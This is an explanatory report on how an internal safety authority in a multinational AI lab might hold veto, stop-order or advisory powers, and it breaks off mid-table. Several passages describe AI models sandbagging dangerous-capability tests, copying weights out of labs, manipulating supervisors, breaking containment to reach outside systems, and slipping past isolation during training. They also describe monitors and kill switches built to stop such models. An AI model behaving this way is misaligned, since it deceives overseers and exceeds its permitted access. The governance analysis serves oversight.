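# Independence and veto power of an internal safety authority in an international AI lab

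## What a safety authority in a joint AI lab would decide

A joint AI lab is an organization, owned or controlled by several states, that trains frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its safety authority is the internal body that judges whether training or deployment is safe enough to go ahead. Writers on such labs disagree about how much power this body should have. Some would let it refuse permission or order an immediate halt, while others would have it advise and leave the decision to someone else.

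### The lab and its parts

The member states vote in a council. A director heads the lab's management and answers to the council. Technical teams plan the training runs, build the models and test them. The safety authority judges what the teams propose to do, and it could report to the director, to the council or to neither. In each case it depends on the technical teams, because they work with the models every day and notice problems first.

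Proposals for a joint lab differ mostly in how much they would centralize. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one lab for the whole world, with a monopoly on advanced AI and a ban on large training runs everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes less centralization, modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the lab day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions. It would matter a great deal whether a safety veto counted as one of those decisions or as daily management, which the United States would control. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint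 from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), instead takes the European particle physics laboratory as its model and stresses the researchers' autonomy.

No joint lab was operating at the start of December 2026, but on 2 December Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched something close to one with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of the states will be the shareholder of a non-profit company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists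 and entrepreneurs will help pick the leadership and the first lines of research, but the article mentions no safety body.

Whether EFAI will count as a frontier lab is uncertain. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI will work on frontier models and is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The founders value the first phase's resources at more than a billion euros, but that includes computing time and engineering help. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, enough to run about 11,400 processors around the clock. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training. EFAI is somewhere near that threshold, but its founders also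 want to work on simulation and models of the physical world, where the threshold may be different.

Other governments spent the autumn on rules, supply chains and warnings, and none of these efforts would have states build models together. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It adds that Washington and Beijing had discussed, but not yet put into operation, a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

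### One model from plan to release

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes in some detail what can go wrong while a government lab develops a model. The technical dangers also apply to a joint lab, but her chain of command does not carry over to a council of states because her lab belongs to the United States alone. She would place checkpoints, which a model may not pass without permission, at several steps in its development. A stop means something different at each step and generally gets more expensive as the work goes on, so it helps to follow one model through them.

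In the planning stage, the technical teams decide the training run's size, data and purpose. No dangerous model exists yet, but the forecast of the model's capabilities can be wrong, because developers poorly understand how computing power relates to performance and new capabilities regularly surprise them. If the authority stops the run at this point, the lab does not allocate the processors. It loses time, and perhaps the use of hardware it has reserved, but no finished work.

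The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, using thousands of processors for weeks or months. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a sufficiently powerful model could become dangerous before pre-training ends. It might manipulate the people who supervise it, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers outside the lab. She thinks pausing a run is technically simple and expects any delay to come from getting permission. She also wants the data centre cut off from outside networks for security. That rules out a remote switch, so a named person in the building would have to carry out an order to pause.

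EFAI's computing time is to come from public infrastructure in the member states. If a training run used machines in three countries, a stop order would have to bind three national operators, none of whom work for the lab. The order would also have to settle what happens to the saved weights, because someone could still steal a half-trained model.

During post-training, the teams refine the raw model for particular fields, add safety features and test it. The test results can mislead. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can distinguish a test from real use, which could let them sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) refers to incidents in which AI models got past weak isolation and compromised external systems. So a stop at this stage may need one instruction to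 end the training or test and another to cut the connection and warn whoever is on the other end.

Internal use begins when the lab's staff start using the model, for example to write code or run experiments. Staff could misuse the model, and somebody could steal its weights while it is in daily use. Stopping internal use means withdrawing access, which is easy at first but becomes disruptive within about six months, as many of the lab's projects come to rely on the model.

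The authority would next decide whether to widen a model's permissions by giving it a connection to the internet, more computing power, access to sensitive data, or authority over certain decisions. This involves no new training and can look like a routine IT request. But a model that was harmless in a closed environment may not be harmless in an open one. Rules that cover only training and release would miss this stage. The lab can withdraw a permission within minutes, but it cannot undo what the model did with it.

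Release, the last stage, can take several forms. If the lab offers the model as a service on its own machines, it can switch the service off. If it gives copies to member governments, a stop order works only to the extent that those governments obey it. If it publishes the weights, a stop order has no effect on the copies. EFAI's founders speak of open science and have not yet settled the licences for models and their weights, so the first European joint lab will face this choice.

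### Why internal use matters as much as release

Several of the worst outcomes, including theft, misuse by insiders and a model's escape from the lab's control, can happen before the public has heard of the model. A safety decision made only at release, when most people first encounter a model, could therefore come too late.

The second reason is that labs use their models to do AI research. In the autumn of 2026, a group of researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a paper on the automation of this work. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) summarizes the mechanism the paper describes, in which AI systems take over research work and help build more capable successors, which speed up the work again. Since a lab can run many copies at once, full automation might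 add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress could then take months. The paper cites company figures, including Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

All of this would happen before release. If the safety authority first saw a model when the lab wanted to publish it, the model might already have helped to build the next one. In 2023, Hausenloy and his co-authors argued that auditing finished systems was insufficient because a system might improve rapidly during training. They wanted the means to abort a run at the first signs of danger.

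The paper does not claim that the feedback loop is certain. Hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. But theft and misuse are also reasons to control internal use, and neither depends on the loop. Unlike internal use, publishing a model's weights is irreversible. This is a reason to be strict about release, but it hardly justifies lax control in the months before.

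Internal use could also favor some members of a joint lab over others. The same paper warns that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. The lab itself might create such a lead if one country's staff or agencies could use a powerful model half a year before the others. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a lab could approve internal use for some purposes and refuse it for others. A council of rival states would probably want that option to prevent any member from gaining a lead, as well as for safety.

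### Five powers that people run together

A phrase like "the safety body must have teeth" can refer to at least five different powers, which differ in what the holder may do and in what happens when the holder does nothing.

| Power | What the holder may do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that the decision-maker is free to reject | The work goes ahead |
| Veto | Refuse permission before an activity starts | The work does not start |
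| Stop order | Halt an activity already under way | The work continues |
| Standard-setting | Fix the tests and limits that every model has to meet | The old standard stays in force |
| Waiver | Excuse one model or one training run from a requirement | The requirement applies |

A veto requires the technical teams to persuade the authority, typically with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To issue a stop order, the authority must first notice a problem. If it held only a veto, it could do nothing about a run that went wrong after being approved. With only a stop order, its effectiveness would depend on the quality of its information.

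Standard-setting attracts less attention than either, although it can matter more. One such standard is how often a lab must test a model for dangerous capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If a lab's next model has 64 times the effective compute of its last, OpenAI's rule triggers six rounds of tests on the way, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Whoever sets the multiple therefore decides how far a model can develop between tests, even without using a veto.

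A safety authority's veto is worth little unless the authority also controls waivers, or at least learns of them in time to object. For example, a rule might bar a model from internal use until tests show that it cannot copy its weights out of the lab. If the tests are inconclusive but the director can grant a waiver "for research purposes", the model can go into use anyway. The safety authority then has no grounds for a veto, because the lab has formally met every requirement that still applies.

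The five powers can be divided among different people. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a board sets the limits and grants permission, while technical staff and the US President can each order a halt.

### Independence, capture and sidelining

Formal independence is written into the rules on appointment, removal, budget and reporting. For example, the lab's founding treaty might give the head of the safety authority a fixed term and forbid the director to dismiss her. She demonstrates independence in practice if she refuses a training run that both the director and the largest funder want, and still has her post and her staff a year later. Either kind of independence can exist without the other, because a respected scientist may successfully refuse a run without legal protection, and a well-protected official may never try to refuse one.

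Safety bodies can also fail through capture or sidelining, which look alike from outside because the dangerous run goes ahead in both cases. A captured body serves the interests of those it oversees, or of one of its sponsors, instead of its mandate. For example, the authority's members might expect their next jobs from the lab's management and approve whatever management sends them. A sidelined body's judgement is intact, but it is denied the chance to use it. For example, the authority might keep a veto over "deployment" but never receive the file because the director classifies six months of internal use as an "extended test".

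The remedies differ too. One would address capture by looking at who appoints the members, who pays them and where they work afterwards. A sidelined body needs access, as well as exact rules on which activities require its permission. More independence might even make sidelining worse, if managers share less information with a body they cannot influence.

### Four views on who should hold the power to stop

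One view is that the lab needs a safety authority with a veto that the director cannot override. A second is that experts should advise and one accountable decision-maker should decide. A third is that a regulator outside the lab should hold the power. The roughly 400 scientists in Report's article similarly asked for independent oversight and an international body to set containment standards. A fourth view is that every worker should have the right to halt a task they believe is dangerous, without penalty.

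A lab could combine some of these, but their supporters part on the following points:

- whether formal independence changes decisions at all when a deadline or a rival presses
- whether the lab's management or the member states are likelier to capture the safety body
- who appoints and removes its members, and how far nationality should count beside merit
- who pays for it, and whether the lab can cut, delay or redirect the money
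- how much it can see of the models, the training runs and the staff
- who can override a veto or a stop order, and when a stop lapses
- whether a body with a veto would stop too much

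## The case for a binding veto inside the lab

Supporters of a binding veto argue that people under schedule pressure should not set their own safety margins. Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest director who has promised the council a new model by spring will tend to read them favourably. NASA acted on the same idea when it gave officials outside a programme the sole power to waive its technical requirements. Supporters also argue that the body holding the veto should be inside the lab, because nobody outside would notice a problem early enough or be able to act at once.

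### Deadlines and reaction times

Hastings-Woodhouse's main example of schedule pressure is the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the rush to build the bomb. The project also accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She expects an AI lab to face a similar temptation when tests are inconclusive and its leaders fear that an adversary will overtake them.

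Joint ownership would not remove this pressure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have substantial AI resources but cannot reach the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The partnership would aim to reach the frontier and then match or even pass it, while the projected cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A lab that starts behind and needs that much money will have deadlines. On the other hand, the paper also describes reliable AI as an unmet market need that these countries are well placed to serve, and a lab that sells reliability has a commercial reason to tolerate a safety authority that sometimes uses its veto.

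OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence against the claim that managers cannot stop themselves. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and paused the training of its most advanced models. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and keeping it from giving up on hard tasks. Commercial managers weighed the two and chose not to release the model.

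Supporters of a veto can answer that OpenAI paused training only after its agents had entered government websites without authorization. The company also set its own condition for restarting, which was confidence in its additional safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the pause began. Resuming may have been right, but a lab that depends on its managers' judgement has no protection when that judgement is bad.

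The argument about reaction time is easier to check, because OpenAI has since built a central stop mechanism called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Every research task has an identifier, and the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces a response. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room denies the request. The model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene, with the delay arising because the system stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. The system is already used for research on frontier models.

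The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. An outside regulator could, in principle, have access to the same switch, but it would find it harder to match the monitoring. OpenAI says a monitor, an AI model that watches the model in training, caught a September incident in which a model used internet address lookups to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. In a joint lab, somebody would have to decide what such a monitor looks for and who may switch it off, and an internal safety authority is the obvious candidate.

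### An expert board with legal power

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 report contains the most detailed design for an internal body with this kind of power. She wrote it for a US government project and drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. No government has tried the design, so the evidence for it is limited to argument and precedents from other fields.

A civilian-led board of technical experts sits at the top. She insists that the experts be full members with binding votes, unlike the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, which counseled the US President on nuclear energy in 1945. The physicists were not full members, and the committee could ignore them. She also warns against treating machine learning publications as proof of competence. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would recruit people who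 have specifically studied loss of control and serious misuse, including from independent testing organizations such as METR.

An act of Congress would authorize the board to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a model inside the project for particular kinds of research. The board could also order the technical teams to report to it. If a junior employee triggered an emergency pause and nobody resolved the concern at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume.

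She suggests four checkpoints:

1. before pre-training, once the plans for the run are final
2. after pre-training and before post-training
3. before internal use, whether for all purposes or only some
4. before each expansion of the model's permissions.

Public release is not on the list. That is understandable, since a national security project might never publish its models and she offers the checkpoints as examples. But a joint lab that planned to release models or share them with its members would have to add a fifth checkpoint.

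At every checkpoint the technical teams must present a safety case, and the board can refuse a model without showing that it is dangerous. She compares this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a reactor design to show that a large core meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. No comparable number exists for AI, and she wants the board to set one for each type of risk. It might, for example, tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of a harmful concentration of power. Each safety case would also include an emergency plan for dangers that appear after internal use begins. If the teams cannot make the case, the model cannot pass the checkpoint, even if the only reason is that nobody yet knows how to make one.

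Under one proposal, the board would need a supermajority to let a model pass a checkpoint or to resume training after a pause. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are less risky and easier to reverse, such as approving a new testing method or changing the reporting requirements.

### Two teams that check the evidence

The board would depend on evidence from the people it oversees, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds two teams that do not build models. An internal audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. Checking that the rules work matters because a fix can hide a larger failure. For example, training might teach a model to behave well in tests without changing what it does elsewhere. She would base the team partly on a group at Anthropic whose job is to show how the company's safety methods could fail.

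A separate risk-monitoring team would report, before each checkpoint, the probability of each serious outcome if the project went ahead. It would also forecast the risk several steps further on. Its staff would not choose safety measures or decide whether to train. This separation draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, which distinguished estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. Deciding involves value judgements, which can distort the estimate if the same people do both. The Council decided against recommending separate staff because it worried that the two groups would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate staff, and proposes regular meetings, perhaps weekly, so that the groups keep sharing information.

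The estimates are the weak point. She acknowledges that nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts disagree enormously about their likelihood. She expects forecasts about the next stage of development to be better than long-range ones, which seems right and is a reason to have many checkpoints. She also suggests that the team could use the project's own models as forecasters, with the board's approval. This looks risky if a model might conceal its abilities.

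### Seven members and five votes

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or what fraction counts as a supermajority. Suppose, for example, that the board has seven members and needs five votes to proceed with a model. Any three members can then block it, because only four votes remain. Someone who wants to force through an unsafe model has to control five members, instead of the four needed under a simple majority.

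The rule also helps against honest mistakes. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of wrongly voting for a dangerous model, independently of the others. A board that needs four votes would approve it about 3.3% of the time, and one that needs five would approve it about 0.5% of the time. However, the rule also leads to more refusals of safe models. If each member has the same 20% chance of wrongly voting against a safe model, requiring five votes instead of four raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from about 3.3% to 14.8%. In practice the members would all read the same safety case and risk report, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the benefit would be smaller.

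The protection has two gaps. A sponsor who wants to delay the lab, perhaps because a company at home competes with it, needs only three members to block an approval. And if a simple majority can change the reporting requirements and testing methods, a sponsor with four members can weaken the tests that would reveal a dangerous model, even though it lacks the votes to approve one. A joint lab would do better to require five votes to loosen any standard and four to tighten one.

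If the rule requires five votes regardless of attendance, two vacancies mean that the remaining five members must be unanimous, so any one of them can stop the lab. If it requires five-sevenths of those present, four votes are enough at a meeting of five, and a sponsor gains by keeping opponents away. The first rule is safer, provided that someone has a duty to fill vacancies quickly.

### What changes when several states own the lab

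The founding treaty would have to create any board with authority over a joint lab, because Congress could not. Each country that hosts a data centre would also have to give the board's decisions force in its own law. No single member could normally rewrite the treaty, so the board would be better protected than one created by an act of Congress, which Congress could repeal. But the members would also find it harder to correct a badly designed board.

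In the US design, the President can order a halt. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead describes a project with nine founding members. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the project. The members would also hold parts of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The switches serve a political purpose, and a leader could use one because of a safety warning or a trade dispute. The safety authority would have to establish the reason before advising on a restart.

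Forethought's voting rules might also let the United States approve a training run alone. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's examples of major decisions include deployment and the release of model weights, but not the start of a training run. If starting a run counted as an ordinary decision, the United States would have enough votes to approve it. A board on Hastings-Woodhouse's model would prevent this, as long as the council could not overrule the board by a simple majority.

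Intelligence about rivals would be another difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a division separate from the developers to track the progress of foreign AI projects, because an exaggerated threat could justify faster work. In a joint lab, much of this intelligence would come from the member states' agencies. A member that wanted the lab to work faster could overstate a rival's progress, and the others might be unable to check the claim.

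### What MAGIC offers

The MAGIC proposal addresses the source of schedule pressure by giving one lab a worldwide monopoly, so that no competitor could legally overtake it. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the lab first build provably safe models that match existing capabilities, and only then slowly extend them. If the lab could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. The researchers also want a way to abort training, but they do not specify who would give the order, the standard of proof or the vote required. They do not claim to settle these details, since they set aside the political and legislative questions and present MAGIC as one possible scenario.

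*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up by one of the three, describes an emergency system with continuous monitoring, an alarm and a "kill switch" that halts development or withdraws a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a training run. Such drills are a good idea for any joint lab, since a stop order that nobody has practised may fail when needed. But the paper puts "regulators" in control of the switch in one passage and "world leaders" in another, and powerful systems could be built only if both the lab's researchers and world leaders found the evidence compelling. If they disagreed, a lab would need a voting rule like the one Hastings-Woodhouse supplies.

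### Three problems with the design

Strict safety cases may be impossible for the models that matter most. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, and that it is unclear how long the necessary research would take. She argues that the project should keep the standard anyway and expect to pause, perhaps for long periods.

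This is consistent, but hard on the states that pay. After a year without a new model, they would probably press the board to accept a weaker kind of safety case, and companies already use the term more loosely. The Insider reports that at OpenAI any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that during the research phase the company relies heavily on isolation and security because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. A safety case of this type rests on the claim that the model cannot get out, which is easier to support than the claim that it would do no harm if it did. Such a case might be enough for a joint lab's first two checkpoints, although OpenAI concluded from its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July that isolation alone is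 not enough. It is much weaker at the fourth checkpoint, where the purpose is to give the model more access.

The second problem is that technical and strategic judgements are hard to separate. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety. It could halt a model, but other officials would decide how to use AI for strategic purposes or whether to negotiate with an adversary after a pause. She admits that the division is not clear-cut. Fear of falling behind could affect how much risk board members tolerate, even if they do not intend it. She also gives the example of a model that forecasts world events. The board could test how often it makes things up, but the decision to use it also depends on how adversaries would react and whether its forecasts might be self-fulfilling. She proposes separating the two kinds of question as far as possible, which is reasonable for one government.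 When several governments share a lab, even a purely technical refusal may help one and hurt another, and the one it hurts will suspect a political motive. Publishing the technical reasons to all member governments would help, though it would not settle every dispute.

The final objection is that a veto would give a handful of experts great power over what may become the world's most important technology. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that limiting the board to technical safety partly addresses this, and that a few companies already hold similar power. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of her report. A veto is also a narrower power than a director's, since the board cannot order anyone to build anything. Her third checkpoint is the exception, because a board that can approve a model for drug research and refuse it for cyber defence is choosing what the lab's most powerful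 model does. In a joint lab, it may also be choosing which members benefit. One remedy would be to let the board refuse a use only because of a stated danger, and let the council choose among the safe uses.

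## The case for expert advice and an accountable decision-maker

Other writers would give the safety authority no veto. On this view, whoever answers for the lab's results should also decide whether to train, release or stop a model. The authority would examine the evidence and give its opinion, which the director or the council could reject.

A board with a veto has lopsided incentives. People will blame it if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but if it refuses a safe model and a useful drug arrives two years late, hardly anyone will connect the two events. The board therefore has a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and its members never have to justify the delay to the states that paid for the model.

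A veto may also weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. Engineers who know that a separate board must approve their work may come to see safety as the board's job and concentrate on producing documents that will pass review. After an accident, the director can point out that the experts approved the work. If the board is only advisory, a director who ignores its warning cannot shift the blame this way, because the decision was the director's alone.

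The remaining argument is about democracy. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will escape, but how much risk to accept, and in return for what, is a political choice. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they cannot remove a board of experts whose posts a treaty protects.

These arguments are weakest for the most serious risks, because decision-makers are held to account after the event. A minister who loses office over a failed satellite sets an example for the next minister, but punishing one who allowed an irreversible catastrophe would achieve very little.

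### Who decides in CFG's blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* applies this view to a joint lab. The lab's council, the Member Representative Board, would have one political representative per state, perhaps with an extra seat for the European Commission. Votes could depend partly on how much each state invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG prefers politicians to scientists or industry leaders because advanced AI is political anyway, and a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence.

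Two boards of independent experts report to the council. The Scaling and Deployment Board is the more important one for stopping a model. The council appoints its members, and the lab's executive director has no authority over them. They advise the council and the director on whether to scale up a research programme or release a model more widely. They help management write the lab's safety framework, which sets stricter security and deployment standards as models become more capable, and they audit whether the lab follows it. The council has the final say on the framework and on "significant" decisions about scaling and release.

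The executive director heads a team of five directors who together make all internal decisions. She holds "overriding power" within that team and can appoint and dismiss the other four. The council can replace her, so she has power over her colleagues but not over the member states. But one of those colleagues, the director of security, shares responsibility with the Scaling and Deployment Board for enforcing the safety framework from day to day, and she could dismiss him for enforcing it too strictly.

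Suppose the technical teams want to train a model with ten times the computing power of the last one, and the Scaling and Deployment Board advises against it. If everyone agrees that the run is significant, the council decides. If the executive director treats it as a routine step in an existing programme, the council may not hear of it in time, because it stays out of daily operations and gets management's reports only once a quarter. Internal use and wider permissions are even easier to describe as routine. A model could be in use for almost three months before the council learned of it from a report.

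The blueprint is also ambiguous about the experts' power. In one passage, the council approves scaling decisions "proposed by" the Scaling and Deployment Board. Read literally, this means the council could not approve a run that the experts had declined to propose, which would give the experts a veto. Another passage describes their recommendations as advisory, which is presumably what CFG intends. A treaty would have to settle whether the experts have a veto.

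CFG leaves room for stronger checks later. It wants the lab to adopt a Responsible Governance Plan that lists in advance the thresholds at which the lab must add new oversight. The plan could, for example, give the Scaling and Deployment Board a veto once models reach a certain level of danger. This is perhaps the most promising part of the design, since the states would agree to the veto before anyone knew whose project it would block. However, one passage requires the executive director as well as the council to approve the plan, so the person it might constrain could reject it.

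The council's accountability is less clear. CFG accepts that no outside body would formally oversee the council, and relies on citizens to hold their own representatives responsible for strategic decisions. When many states vote by weighted supermajority, each minister can say that the others carried the vote. As a remedy, CFG proposes that the lab publish parts of its internal audits, assess safety in public, protect whistleblowers and disclose the capabilities of its models, including those still in training. Voters could then at least compare the council's decisions with what the lab knew.

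### What Forethought leaves to a majority

Experts have an even smaller role in Forethought's plan, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI". The draft treaty mentions an expert committee only for deciding, if necessary, whether AI has reached the level of AGI. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could presumably start or stop such a run.

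The main check on training is a responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. A two-thirds supermajority of the voting share would have to agree on it, so even if the United States decided on each training run, the other members could influence the rules.

The other members' influence would depend on how the project counted shares. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. Suppose they bought all of the 23% that the plan reserves for new investors. If their shares still counted towards the total, the United States would hold 52% and need other members' support to reach two-thirds. If only voting shares counted, it would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could adopt the scaling policy alone. The separate requirement that two-thirds of the founding members agree would be a safeguard, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

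Forethought argues that pausing the project for even a few months could be hugely valuable during a period of very fast progress, and it wants a monopoly on AGI partly to make such pauses feasible. But whoever controlled the majority would decide whether to pause. Kill switches in the data centres would let the other founding members stop the project in an emergency, but Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept them. It suggests that each founding member could instead own some of the processors and destroy them if it thought the others had broken the agreement. That might deter a seizure of the project, but no government would destroy its own processors over an inconclusive safety test.

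### An adviser that the government must answer

Advisory bodies can have real influence. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the sites where the Department of Energy builds nuclear weapons and cleans up radioactive waste. It is independent of the department but belongs to the executive branch. According to the board's *A General Description*, it started in October 1989 and has a staff of almost 100. The President appoints its five members for staggered five-year terms.

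The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only make recommendations, but the law requires the Secretary of Energy to give it prompt and unfettered access to facilities, staff and information. The Secretary must also answer every formal recommendation within 45 days of its publication. The Board explains that the Secretary can reject a recommendation in full or in part, but must produce an implementation plan within another 90 days for any that are accepted. The Board must consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible, which partly answers the complaint that experts ignore the cost of caution.

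By 2009 the Board had issued 50 sets of recommendations, which according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendations* contained 227 specific ones. Individual cases show the range of responses, although they do not give a rate of acceptance:

- In January 1996, Conway (1996), in *Board Response to the DOE's Partial Acceptance of Recommendation 95-2*, replied as the Board's chairman to a Secretary who had accepted only part of a recommendation.
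- In 2014 the department accepted a recommendation on emergency response after a truck fire and a release of radioactive material. Jacobson and Fletcher (2014), in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*, report that it needed more than the required year to carry it out.
- In 2019 the department rejected a recommendation to protect workers at the Savannah River tritium facilities from fires and explosions, as Leone (2019), in *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*, reports.
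- In 2020 it accepted part of a recommendation on nuclear safety rules. The Board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation a year later. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) appeared 20 months after the first version.

The Savannah River case shows how the duty to answer can keep an issue open. The Board feared that the department had rejected its advice because most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) describes the department's efforts to avoid a legal fight over whether the Board's recommendations covered these workers. The Board could not force the department to act, but in 2023 it asked for yearly reports on safety improvements at the site. The department missed the deadline for the 2026 report.

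By then the arrangement was breaking down more widely. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history, though the department had cooperated fully for most of the previous three decades. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. It had withdrawn the Board's access to a regular safety call between sites and to several routine reports. It had also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. The Board could not complete some of its reviews, including one of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosive devices from stray current.

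The department's officials argued that some of the material was internal or preliminary and that some was outside the Board's remit. They may be partly right, since the letter gives only the Board's side. But the Secretary had not answered the Board's letter asking for a way forward, and the restrictions coincided with a considerable increase in production. This is sidelining in the sense used earlier, because the Board still had its legal powers but no longer had the information it needed to use them.

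A joint lab could copy the duty to answer, with two changes. First, the work would have to wait until the director had replied in writing, because a lab could finish pre-training a model in the 135 days that US law allows for an answer and a plan. Second, somebody must act when the director does not reply. The Board can complain to Congress, which in 2021 ordered the two agencies to write down how access would work. In a joint lab, the safety authority would complain to the council, and it would have little other recourse if the council ignored it.

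### Safety committees in the AI companies

AI companies offer more relevant evidence than nuclear weapons plants, because they build frontier models and have stopped work on some of them. Their managers make most of the decisions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up bodies to check management's power.

Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board, with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. This is close to a veto, but it applies only at launch, and the accidents that led OpenAI to stop work in 2026 happened earlier, during testing and training.

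Anthropic divides the task differently. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had the chief executive and a member of staff, the responsible scaling officer, jointly approve training and deployment decisions on the basis of tests and safeguards. The company's board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the company's 2023 description, the trustees can elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. They cannot block a model themselves, but if they disagreed with a decision, they could choose directors who might replace the chief executive. That would be too slow to stop a training run, but it might influence the next one.

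The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. But a pledge to pause is most needed when developers are competing, and Anthropic was able to rewrite its own. A joint lab could put such a pledge in its treaty, where the director could not change it.

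### The stops of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year. They presented the stops below as their own decisions.

| Stop | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pauses | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for some frontier training, longer for the largest runs | OpenAI's account, and outside reports on the attack |
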